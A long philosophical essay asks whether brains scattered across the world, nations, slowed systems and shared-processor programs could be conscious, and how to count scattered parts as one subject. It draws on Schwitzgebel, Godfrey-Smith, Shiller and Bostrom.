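Schwitzgebel imagines supersquids, which are as clever and artistic as humans, write philosophy and describe their dreams. Their brains lie mostly in their thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can detach the tentacles and send them hunting across the sea, while transceivers keep the whole brain working almost as before. Schwitzgebel thinks that denying them experience because of the gaps would be a prejudice against things in separate pieces, which he calls "contiguism". A supersquid with detached tentacles is very close to a scattered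 interacting system, although its pieces are much larger than neurons.

Schwitzgebel imagines antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and behave like people, but have ten million insects doing the work of neurons. They think about ten times more slowly than we do. They love Shakespeare's plays, though no single insect knows who he was. If antheads are conscious, a conscious mind can have separate animals as parts. Most materialists also accept that rabbits are conscious, so a conscious mind needn't be very intelligent. Schwitzgebel infers that a fairly unintelligent group spread over a large area could be conscious, and he argues that the United States is such a group.

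A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. If one in 300 of these receptors is carrying information from one person to another, the number of connections is the same:

(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

The nation also pursues goals and responds to threats. Its army steers around mountains, and the Pentagon monitors the army. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States shows at least as much intelligence and coordination as a small mammal.

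The match in numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because millions of people who watch the same broadcast receive copies of one signal, whereas different neurons can send different signals. Schwitzgebel agrees that an enormous computer download wouldn't be conscious, and he also appeals to features such as goals and self-monitoring. But these features are very general, and a theory could require a more specific organization that the United States lacks. He is cautious about his conclusion, and says the argument might instead be a challenge to find criteria that exclude the United States, or a reason to distrust universal theories of consciousness.

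### Bans on conscious parts

One could exclude both nations by denying that a conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. In 1965, to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain, Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain divides into parts that can each feel pain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a related principle, the exclusion postulate, under which, if one system that integrates information lies inside another, only the one that integrates more is conscious.

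Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam gives no argument for his rule, and that both Putnam's rule and Tononi's principle have strange consequences. Block had already objected that, on Putnam's rule, you would lose consciousness if tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and each took over the work of one neuron, even though you would still say you were conscious. Tononi's principle similarly implies that if a sufficiently large and complicated election integrated more information than a voter's brain, every voter would lose consciousness at once, and adding a single postal ballot could be enough to cause this.

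François Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) defends a narrower ban, which applies only to groups whose conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel replied that this principle is ad hoc, may not exclude the groups that actually exist, and makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on the internal structure of its members.

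That charge is fair if the only reason for a ban is to avoid an unwelcome result. Functionalists have particular trouble finding another reason, because they judge a part by what it does for the whole. If a creature does exactly what a neuron did, it isn't clear why the creature's own experiences should matter.

Other objections to Schwitzgebel don't forbid conscious parts outright. Fred Dretske suggested that a conscious being's representations can't depend on the conscious states of others in the way that the meaning of a thermometer's markings depends on its users. Schwitzgebel answers that Americans are parts of the United States, not outside users of it. Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the abilities of the United States come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel admits that this would be plausible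 for a mammoth steered by two intelligent creatures in its hump, but he doubts that it applies to 300 million people who exchange a great deal of information. Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires a kind of fast neural synchrony. Schwitzgebel replies that this would exclude aliens who behaved like us but processed information more slowly.

Most of these proposals leave a radio-linked brain untouched, as the table shows.

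| Proposed requirement | Block's nation | United States | Radio-linked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conscious parts | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed, unless single neurons are conscious |
| No part integrates more information than the whole | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Allowed, if the links keep the whole integrated |
| Representations don't depend on others' conscious states | Excluded, if citizens count as others | Excluded, if citizens count as others | Allowed |
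| Abilities come mainly from relations between parts | Allowed, since each citizen's task is trivial | Disputed | Allowed |
| Fast neural synchrony | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on the delays |

Even a theory that requires conscious systems to contain neurons would not exclude the scattered brain. It would also have to require that the neurons be close together, and a functionalist would need to explain why closeness matters if every signal arrives as before.

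### What counts as a workspace

Distance plays no part in either global workspace theory or higher-order theory. If the radio-linked brain keeps its original timing, its activity counts as global broadcast on all three readings: the workspace ignites, its content reaches the receiving processes, and those processes can use the content for new tasks.

The scattered brain also meets the conditions set by the higher-order theories. The state that represents her sensation of green has its usual causes and effects, still covaries with the sensation, and occurs in neurons with the right history. It therefore keeps its content on all three accounts of content, whereas in scattered replay it does so on one at most. Carruthers's condition is met too, since the sensation can still cause a higher-order thought. If either theory's condition is sufficient for experience in any system, that theory implies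 that the scattered brain sees green, unless the neurons must also form a single subject.

The United States is harder to classify. If a workspace is anything that makes one content available to many specialized processes, the nation has one. News of an attack reaches the army, Congress, airlines and schools within hours, and each uses it differently. But Dehaene's workspace handles only one content at a time and keeps others out, whereas the army can keep working on one problem while Congress discusses another.

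It is equally unclear whether the nation has higher-order states. Schwitzgebel's examples of self-representation include the census and the State Department's statements on foreign affairs. A census represents the size of the population, which isn't a mental state. A statement of the nation's position on Iran comes closer, but only if the nation has an attitude for it to describe. Schwitzgebel says higher-order theorists tell us too little about first-order states to settle whether a nation has any.

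We could make the nation qualify by describing the function more loosely, but very small systems would then qualify too. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) gives examples. Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent network. A competition with a single winner needs three competing neurons, three input neurons and perhaps one more to control how closely an input must match. These seven neurons can sustain a winning pattern, learn, and hold something in working memory. If any of these features were enough for experience, a network of seven or fewer neurons would have it.

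Adding more neurons doesn't solve the problem, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. Giving a small network attention may take only one extra input, and nine neurons in three loosely connected groups can score highly on one measure of complexity. Herzog and colleagues conclude that such features are at most part of what is sufficient for consciousness.

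Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, apply the argument to both theories. Two neurons connected to a small recurrent hub count as a global workspace in the loosest sense, as would the four-part toy workspace. If a higher-order state is just a second stage of processing that represents the first, any two-stage computer program has one. A theorist can avoid this by requiring humanlike thoughts, but must then explain what makes something a thought in an animal or a machine. Workspace theorists themselves build tiny models. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, used a "minimal network" to study why people miss obvious stimuli. Such a model can help explain conscious access without having any experience, provided the theory requires more for experience than the model includes.

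Each row of the table adds one requirement to those in the rows above it. The scattered brain in the last column spans the world and runs more slowly than normal.

| What the workspace must do | Small network | United States | Slowed scattered brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one content to several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let one content win a competition and hold off its rivals | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
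| Make that content usable by humanlike memory, language and planning | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Do all this within a few hundred milliseconds | No | No | No |

A description detailed enough to exclude the small network can also exclude the United States. The scattered brain is much harder to exclude, because it copies the organization of a human brain in every respect except the distance between its parts and the effects of that distance, most clearly on timing.

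### Signals across the world

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The longest distance over the Earth's surface is half its circumference, or about 20,000 kilometres, so a signal takes at least

20,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1 seconds, or 100 milliseconds.

Suppose a signal between two neurons took 5 milliseconds when both were in the skull. If every such delay becomes 100 milliseconds and everything else slows to match, the brain runs twenty times slower. An ignition that took 300 milliseconds now takes 6 seconds, and a thought that took one minute now takes twenty minutes.

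Scattering a brain's parts doesn't always slow it down. Light in fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in 5 milliseconds. If a fibre link replaced the entire 5-millisecond delay between two neurons, and the equipment added no delay, the neurons could be that far apart and still exchange signals on time. A 1-millisecond delay would allow 200 kilometres. A brain could therefore be spread over a small country without any change in timing, and a functionalist who objects only to slowness would have no objection.

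To slow a worldwide brain uniformly, engineers would have to slow the membranes and chemistry inside each cell by the same factor as the signals between cells. They would also have to delay signals between nearby neurons so that these didn't arrive too early. A cortical neuron adds up signals that arrive within roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds of one another, because charge leaks away through its membrane. Without slower membranes, if signals that used to arrive 5 milliseconds apart arrived 100 milliseconds apart, the effect of the earlier one would largely fade before the later one came. The neuron might then fail to fire, and the network would no longer have the same organization.

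If they succeed, the neurons fire in the same order as before, with the same relative timing. Block sees no reason why the speed should matter. He imagines meeting creatures who look almost motionless to us until we watch time-lapse films of them talking to each other. They can understand us only by watching films of us in slow motion. Schwitzgebel relies on the same intuition for his antheads, and for planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours.

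The slowed participant would have trouble with ordinary life. If her eyes slowed down too, a one-second light would affect her as a 50-millisecond flash affects us, and she might miss it. She couldn't catch a ball or pull her hand from a flame in time. A bare functionalist, who includes behaviour in the role of pain, might doubt that her pain state still plays that role. But these problems come from a mismatch between her speed and that of her surroundings. If the experimenters kept the light on twenty times as long, she could see and report it, and on a workspace account nothing would be missing.

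### Timing and electrical activity as part of the function

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that functionalists ignore time too readily. They tend to treat a mind like a word processor, which can run on different machines at different speeds. In a brain, he says, how long a process takes and whether parallel processes happen at the same time can both be functionally relevant. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask for a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. Two systems can only be more or less similar in function, depending on how closely we look.

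Events that used to coincide still do in the uniformly slowed brain, so simultaneity gives no reason to deny that it has experience. The total time does change. Godfrey-Smith says that if a process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is slightly different too. By the same reasoning, making the process last twenty times longer might make the experience very different, or just longer. Showing that no experience remains would take a further argument.

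Godfrey-Smith makes a stronger case about electrical activity. Besides sending spikes to particular targets, neurons take part in large-scale rhythms that researchers can detect with electrodes on the scalp. These rhythms depend partly on ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. He conjectures that experience depends on both kinds of activity together. He thinks this would help explain why sights, bodily feelings and mood blend into one experience, since many influences can alter a diffuse rhythm at once.

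Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from fruit flies. When researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view, they recorded a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in its brain. The rhythm grew or shrank with reward and became much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, but the researchers activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small one more interesting. The fast rhythm then synchronized with the small object's flicker. This connects the rhythm with attention, but it doesn't show that flies have experiences or that the rhythm produces them. Block has asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect our experience if such rhythms matter, and Godfrey-Smith concedes this is a good question.

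Neurons in separate dishes would lose some of this activity because they would no longer share the fluid through which weak currents pass. A radio link that transmits only spikes wouldn't replace those currents. It also wouldn't carry nitric oxide, a small molecule that spreads between neurons, blood vessels and glia and affects how synapses change. Godfrey-Smith uses nitric oxide in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* to show how hard it is to separate the brain's information processing from its chemistry. If these influences are part of the function, a brain linked only by spikes doesn't have the same function as the original.

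But the engineers could add more links. A device in each dish could measure the local voltage and chemistry, and devices elsewhere could reproduce the effects these used to have there. A functionalist would then have to decide why the electric field matters. If it matters because of how it affects neurons, the extra links preserve what matters. If it matters even when it affects nothing, experience depends on a physical property rather than a function, and the view is closer to an electromagnetic theory than to functionalism.

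The copy would still not be exact. Chalmers has argued that a close approximation is enough because brains are noisy, so a replacement does as well as the original if its response falls within the range the original might have produced. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change whenever they are used, so small differences can accumulate until the two systems work quite differently. This is a good reason to doubt that the scattered participant's experiences would stay the same as they would have been in her skull, but a much weaker reason to doubt that she has any, since two people's brains also differ in countless small ways and both people are conscious.

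The LessWrong post *questioning computationalism* describes a growing movement towards "fine-grained" functionalism, which includes more of the brain's detail in the function. Whether this rules out experience in scattered brains depends on which details it includes. If experience requires processes to take milliseconds, a worldwide brain has no experiences, but neither do the antheads or a person whose neurons run twenty times slower inside an ordinary skull. If only relative timing matters, all of them could have experiences.

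## Which scattered parts make up one subject

Suppose the participant's neurons sit in dishes around the world, linked by radio, and she sees green. Her neuron in Oslo shares a shelf with a neuron that belongs to somebody else. Both are alive, send signals, and may fire at the same moment, yet something must make only one of them part of her. We rarely ask what that is when a brain is in a skull, because the skull seems to mark which neurons belong together. Scattered neurons have no such boundary, so the question remains even for someone who fully accepts that scattered brains have experiences.

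The obvious functionalist answer is that neurons belong together if they affect one another in the right way. The neighbouring neuron on the shelf sends its signals to a different network, so it belongs to a different person, although it is thousands of kilometres closer than most of her own neurons. This answer handles the easy cases but runs into difficulty when the links are strange, when two systems run in step, or when the parts keep changing.

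### Dust

A character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) comes to believe that the parts of a mind needn't affect one another. According to his "dust theory", unrelated events across space and time make up a mind as long as some way of picking them out matches the mind's history, even if nobody ever picks them out.

The toy workspace shows how easy such matching is. Its green run has three moments. All four parts begin at red, then the workspace alone is green, then all four are green. That makes twelve values, seven red and five green. To match them, we need seven red traffic lights and five green ones, from any streets and any decades, and a list that assigns each to a part and a moment. A red light in Lagos in 1987 could stand for the workspace at the start, and a green one in Turin in 1954 for report at the end. A brain would need a much longer list, but the universe contains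 a great many events. If matching were enough for experience, every possible experience might already exist among scattered events, regardless of what anyone did to a brain.

Each of the conditions that functionalists use against replay is enough to exclude the dust. If the Lagos light had been green, the Turin light would still have been the colour it was, so the lights lack the alternatives that Chalmers requires. Functionalists who care only about actual causes can also exclude the dust, since none of the twelve lights caused another to change. Neither reason depends on the distances or the dates. If each light's colour had set the colour of the next, even by letters that took years to arrive, the lights would be a very slow scattered interacting system.

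### Strange systems with real causes

Requiring real causes doesn't rule out every odd case. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) uses *carving* to mean a scheme that divides a system into parts and specifies which physical conditions count as which states. Carvings can be very strange. Philosophers have invented the "incar", a car that exists only while it is in a garage and is replaced by an "outcar" when the owner drives out. If functionalists accept every carving, they have to attribute consciousness to some systems that almost nobody would call conscious.

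In one of Shiller's examples, a publisher brings out a many-volume atlas of a single brain every year. To prepare each edition, the editors go through the previous one page by page and work out what every neuron would do next, given the brain's latest input. The brain's successive states are recorded on paper, spread across library shelves and over decades. Unlike the states in the dust scenario, they are causally connected, because altering a neuron in one edition would change the next.

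In another example, a wall holds a frozen human brain for every state a brain can be in, and a computer moves an arrow from each brain to the one that would come next. "The brain under the arrow" changes just as a living brain does, though no brain on the wall changes. A third system is a grid of numbered mirrors facing another mirror. As light bounces back and forth, each cell shows deeper and deeper reflections of the whole grid, so its image comes to depend on everything that has happened in the grid. We can then pair each image with the state some part of a brain would have reached. This system is an optical version of one that worried Chalmers, in which every part records the earlier states of all the others.

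Shiller thinks it plausible that none of these systems is conscious, and concludes that functionalists need *integrity constraints*. These require the parts and states that fill a functional role to have some unity apart from that role.

### What integrity might require

Shiller begins with constraints that other philosophers have suggested or that follow naturally from their work. One of these, *contiguity*, requires the material of each part to be connected. Whether radio-linked neurons meet this constraint depends on what counts as a part. They meet it if each part is a single neuron, but not if the workspace is one part made of neurons in a thousand cities. Shiller warns that the functional parts of an ordinary brain might also fail to meet it.

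*Independence* requires that we can locate each part without first checking the states of the others. The wall of frozen brains fails this requirement because the location of every part depends on the arrow. *Separateness* requires that no material serve as two parts at once. This excludes a machine that stores the state of an entire brain as one number and looks up the next number in a table. Radio-linked neurons meet both requirements.

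A *naturalness* requirement excludes parts and states that only a contrived list could pick out, such as the twelve traffic lights. Chalmers rejects this way of excluding Putnam's rock, partly because naturalness comes in degrees. Shiller answers that functionalists who think experience is physical may have to accept that experience has vague boundaries anyway.

Other proposals require the parts to carry meanings or have purposes, which usually depend on the parts' history. Radio-linked neurons keep their history, so they should meet this requirement. But a brain that formed by chance in empty space would have no history, so it would fail even if it matched a conscious person's brain atom for atom. Shiller finds the requirement more reasonable as a condition on computing than on consciousness.

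Shiller then adds seven candidates, mostly by comparing brains with ordinary computers. Three of them concern how easily the physical facts translate into functional ones:

- *Low material complexity.* A satellite photograph shows roughly how an army is doing, but to learn the state of a corporation one has to read its files. Brain scans resemble the photograph, whereas the contents of a computer's memory make sense only through long chains of references.
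- *Robustness.* One stray spike rarely changes what a brain does, but a single altered bit in a program's instructions can stop the program.
- *Order.* Similar functional states should have similar physical forms. Computers break this rule mildly, because some bits in a stored number change how to read the others.

Scattering the parts has little effect on any of these, as long as the radio links are reliable. The other four apply more directly to parts that are spread out or shared.

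*Contrast* requires that we can tell the parts apart without following everything the system does. An anatomist can trace a circuit in an inactive brain. The cells in a computer's memory are all alike, and nothing in a cell shows whether it holds a number, a letter or the address of another cell. Radio-linked neurons fall between the two, since an investigator could sort the dishes into brains by reading the settings on their receivers.

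*Causal integration* requires the parts to cause their own changes of state. Neurons do this by stimulating one another, but a number in memory stays the same until a processor reads it and writes a new one. *Continuity* requires a part to consist of the same material over time, though the material can be replaced gradually. The last candidate, which Shiller discusses under the name *detachment*, requires it to be definite which material makes up a part at each moment while the part plays its role.

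To support causal integration and continuity, Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain and dismantles it. The machine then builds a new frozen brain from fresh atoms, in the state the old one would have reached a moment later, and someone feeds the new brain back in. As this repeats, the series of brains goes through the states of a person having an experience, but Shiller's intuition is that the series has no experience. He claims only that this is plausible even if functionalism is true.

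| Requirement | Radio-linked neurons | Scattered replay | Program on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | Met by single neurons, not by groups | Met by single neurons, not by groups | Often not met |
| Independence | Met | Met | Doubtful, since stored addresses determine where each part is |
| Contrast | Partly met | Not met by circuits | Not met |
| Causal integration | Met | Not met | Not met |
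| Continuity | Met | Met | Often not met |
| Material settled at each moment | Met | Met | Depends on how the computer shares out work |

Radio-linked neurons largely satisfy these constraints, and most of the constraints don't exclude scattered replay either. They concern whether something is a proper part, and a neuron in a dish qualifies. The reason for denying experience to scattered replay is still that the parts no longer affect one another.

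### Principle or convenience

Shiller partly shares the worry that philosophers may devise such constraints just to exclude unwelcome systems. He calls it dangerous to add a condition for each troublesome thought experiment, because success would then depend on whether we had imagined every such case. He hopes that integrity is what the constraints have in common, but describes this as an impression, not an argument. He also finds the case for each of the seven candidates somewhat weak on its own.

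Experiments can't do much to show which constraints are right. Any system organized like a human brain will make the same reports whether or not it meets the constraints, and studying humans can rule out only constraints that humans break. We therefore have to judge the constraints by general standards for theories. Shiller gives the example of a theory that to be conscious is to have a global workspace or to be a toaster. It agrees with the ordinary workspace theory about every human, but we reject it because it is arbitrary.

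By that standard, some constraints are better than others. Causal integration has a basis in functionalism, since mental states cause one another according to functionalism, and separateness is close to Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a system occupy distinct regions. But causal integration may demand too much. If someone changed the number that represents the workspace in a computer's memory, the processor would write a different number to represent report. A functionalist could say that a part doesn't have to be a cause in any stronger sense than this.

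Contrast and order look weaker, because it is hard to see why experience should depend on how easily an investigator could find the parts. Shiller suggests that engineers might make a simulated brain less likely to suffer by encrypting only the numbers involved in pain. The processor would decrypt each number just before using it, so the simulation would still scream, plead and avoid whatever hurt it. Functionalism therefore seems to imply that the simulation would still be in pain, despite the encryption.

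The claim that continuity matters faces an objection modelled on Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. In this thought experiment, the radio-linked participant has a spare set of neurons, kept in the same states as her own, and a switch that moves all the links from one set to the other between signals. If continuity mattered, flipping the switch every second might disturb or end her experience without her noticing, which is the kind of result Chalmers finds hard to believe.

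Shiller himself recommends treating the constraints as open possibilities. He concludes that present computers are unsuitable for building *unambiguously* conscious systems, a much weaker claim than that no such computer could have an experience.

### Splitting a computer lengthwise

Integrity constraints restrict what can count as a part. Even when all the parts meet these constraints, it can be unclear how many systems they make up.

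The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. He leaves open how many persons there are.

He argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably does exist elsewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain. In a 2008 mailing-list post, a contributor who signs as Bruno dismisses this argument as "wishful thinking" and suggests that ethics can survive because some histories are rarer than others. Bruno has a point, since a view can be true and still have awful consequences.

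Bostrom's other argument is about evidence. We measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will read 3.1. We trust our reading because mistaken readings are much less common. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience occurs exactly once, and experiences of reading 3.1 are as common as experiences of reading 2.7. This argument doesn't depend on what we would like to be true, and it seems the better of the two.

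Duplication raises the question of when the second experience begins. Bostrom assumes that running the right program is enough for experience and imagines a computer made of copper wire:

1. Signals pass along a wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running the length of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and carries the halves far apart.

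If every wire, gate and memory cell is split this way, one computer becomes two, both running the same program. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins at step 3. Before that step, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half instead, but after step 3 it could no longer do so. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and step 4 only moves apart two computers that already work separately.

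This is awkward for functionalists who ignore idle devices. No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't change what actually causes what, just as the clamp doesn't when it never has to correct anything. If only actual causes matter, the number of experiences should be the same before and after step 3. If there were two all along, the whole wire could equally contain three computers side by side, or a thousand, limited only by how thin a strand can carry a signal. Campero and colleagues raise this worry when they ask whether the insulator is needed at all. If there is still only one experience after step 3, then either moving the halves apart creates another or Unification is true.

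Bostrom thinks that Klein's theory of dispositions leads to the same answer as counterfactuals, because the halves have no separate dispositions until the insulation is in place. A functionalist could also say that unused capacities matter for counting experiences but not for whether there is any experience to count. Two clocks that always show the same time are two clocks because one could stop without the other, but it doesn't follow that either must be able to stop in order to tell the time. Similarly, even if the neurons on the shelf in Oslo always fired together, they would belong to different people if a change in one network would leave the other unchanged.

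### Fractions of an experience

The split can also happen gradually. Suppose engineers double each gate but let the two outputs rejoin before the next gate. Bostrom thinks this adds no experience, because a single gate's operation is far too simple. If they keep the two paths separate over longer and longer stretches, then at some point the extra circuitry would be enough for a fragment of experience by itself, and that fragment would exist twice while the rest of the experience exists once.

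A stranger case involves unreliable parts. Suppose every gate has a 99 percent chance of giving the right output. A program that needs 1,000 operations would run without a single error with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about once in 23,000 attempts. On one of those lucky runs, the computer goes through exactly the states that a reliable computer would.

Bostrom separates several ways a computer with unreliable gates could produce the right outputs. If each gate contains a reliable mechanism that a fault could have disabled but didn't, the program runs normally, just as a bystander's brain works normally beside a bomb that doesn't explode. If faults did occur and the outputs were right by chance, the run only mimics the program at those points. In the extreme case, it implements the program no more than scattered dust does. The hard case is a gate whose only disposition is to give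 the right output with a certain probability. We can lower that probability step by step until the outputs are pure chance. It would be odd if the whole experience vanished at some exact percentage, and there is no reason for one part of it to vanish before another.

Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) concludes that there can be a fractional number of qualitatively identical experiences. A fractional experience of green would be less of the same experience, rather than an experience of a paler green, in the sense that one person in pain is less pain than two people in identical pain. Bostrom uses this against Chalmers's fading qualia argument. If experience faded in quantity rather than quality as chips replaced neurons, a person halfway through the replacement would not be wrong when she said that red looked bright.

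Half an experience is hard to make sense of if it seems to its subject exactly like a whole one. There may instead be no fact about whether the program ran. Bostrom replies that fractions could still usefully make a vague idea more exact. Either option could describe the noisy brain under a correcting clamp.

### The computer made of water

According to Campero and colleagues, Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson named the slicing problem and illustrated it with a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. One kind of gate releases water through its exit pipe only if both inputs are on. Two jets that meet head-on fall into a cup and run out through the exit pipe, while a single jet shoots past the cup into a drain. With enough gates of a few kinds, the machine could run any program, though it would be enormous.

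The design makes slicing easy. Pressing a button slides thin rigid sheets into all the pipes and gates, along the direction of flow. Each stream becomes two thinner ones, and each of these does the same work as the original. If someone coloured the water on one side, the other side would stay clear. Pressing the button again withdraws the sheets, and the streams merge.

If each separate run has its own experience, pressing the button turns one experience into two without adding any water. Ten successive rounds of slicing, if there were room for them, would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 experiences. If the program simulates someone in pain, pressing the button would create more experiences of pain.

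One can avoid this by returning to Unification and saying that identical runs share one experience. But the problem recurs if a single valve is changed on one side, so that the two runs differ slightly. If the smallest difference is enough for a second experience, changing the valve creates one, which pressing the button was supposed not to do. If a larger difference is needed, some other tiny change will take the system across the threshold. If the second experience arrives gradually, there is again a fractional number of experiences.

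The slicing problem is therefore not a special difficulty for Duplication. Someone who ties experience to the amount of energy in a physical field could say that each half has less experience, but functionalists can't, because the amount of water flowing makes no difference to the program.

### Playing a recording twice

Suppose that on Monday, and again on Tuesday, experimenters replay the recording of the participant seeing green. If an overriding replay produces no experience, repeating it produces none either. People who think the firing is enough to produce experience have to say whether Tuesday's replay adds any experience to Monday's.

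According to Duplication, the replay adds a second experience of green, but according to Unification, it adds nothing. Neither did what happened on Monday, because the same experience had already occurred when she saw the real light. If Unification is true, replaying an animal's agony would cause no further suffering, however often someone did it. Bostrom's argument about torture seems as strong for replays as for copies in distant galaxies.

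Scattered replay makes the counting much worse. Suppose that the experimenters have cut the brain into two halves and play each half's recording twice. If an experience needs one run of each half, and neither timing nor distance nor causal connection matters, nothing determines which left run goes with which right run. All the pairings seem equally good, which gives

2 × 2 = 4 experiences

from two runs of each half. With ten pieces there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and each run of each piece would belong to 512 of them. If one laboratory plays its half three times and the other plays its half once, the answer could be one or three.

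Someone could settle which pieces make up one subject by requiring them to run at the same time, but would then need to answer Zuboff's scientists, who dropped that condition along with the others. If the parts of a scattered system interact, their signals already settle which runs belong together. This is a reason to require that the parts influence one another, independent of whether replay seems absurd.

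### Programs that share machines

Shiller discusses computers because they already scatter and interleave their work. Memory cells that a program treats as neighbours may be physically far apart. A program may use different cells each time it runs, or even during one run, and which processor handles a calculation can depend on which is free. *Nvidia's CUDA*, an older Tom's Hardware guide to Nvidia's graphics chips, describes the same flexibility on a small scale. Each block of related instruction streams stays on a single processor, but which processor gets which block is undefined.

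A single program running on many processors that exchange results resembles the radio-linked brain, and a functionalist can treat it the same way.

In the reverse arrangement, one processor works on many programs in turn. Campero and colleagues report that Shiller asks, in a paper on clusters of graphics processors, what this would do to any experiences the programs had. The experiences might merge, or one subject might have slices of each. Two copies of the toy workspace suggest a simpler answer, which is that the programs remain separate. Suppose the processor updates copy X, then copy Y, then X again, and that the light for X is green and the light for Y is red. If someone changes X's workspace, X's report changes at its next turn, but Y's never does. By the test that separated the neurons in Oslo, X and Y are therefore two systems, even though they share a processor.

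If both copies received the same light, an efficient computer might do the calculation once and store the result for both. There would then be only one run, and so, according to Duplication, at most one experience. The computer's owner would see no difference except lower electricity use.

Taking turns also leaves gaps in the processing. Shiller asks what would happen if someone paused a program for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. If only the order of steps matters, the subject would notice nothing, because the pause leaves no trace in any later state. If real duration matters, as Godfrey-Smith suspects, the pause might stretch the experience or end it. A workspace theorist who requires sustained activity could say that a paused program does not meet that requirement.

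In a third arrangement, successive steps run on different machines. Shiller imagines a neural network with several processors available for each layer, and another processor that sends each layer's results to whichever of the next layer's processors is free. While one layer is running, there is not yet a fact about which processor will run the next, so a functional part that includes both layers has no settled physical makeup. A strict requirement that the makeup be settled would exclude such a part. A functionalist who rejects that requirement can say that it doesn't matter which processor runs a layer, as long as the results arrive and have their usual effects.

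However, the steps can pass a lot of information to one another or only a little. Suppose a program holds a conversation, and a different group of machines works out each reply. The machines within a group exchange the program's internal states, but each new group receives only a transcript of what has been said so far. Two friends who write to each other every day also affect one another, and nobody thinks they have a single stream of experience. So each group might form a single subject while it works out a reply, and the groups together might not form one across the whole conversation.

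Functionalist theories differ in how well they specify when influence between parts is rich enough to make them one subject. On global workspace theory, the parts of one subject are plausibly the processes that can use whatever is in the same workspace. My memory can use what is already in my workspace, whereas a friend's letter has to compete for entry like anything else I read. The theory gives no exact point at which two workspaces become one as the links between them increase.

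This question is harder to answer on higher-order theories, because they require a person to represent her *own* states. Suppose engineers sent the signals from one person's sensation of green to another person's prefrontal cortex, and the signals caused the thought "I am seeing green" there. To decide whether that thought is about the thinker's own state, we would already have to know which scattered parts belong to which subject.
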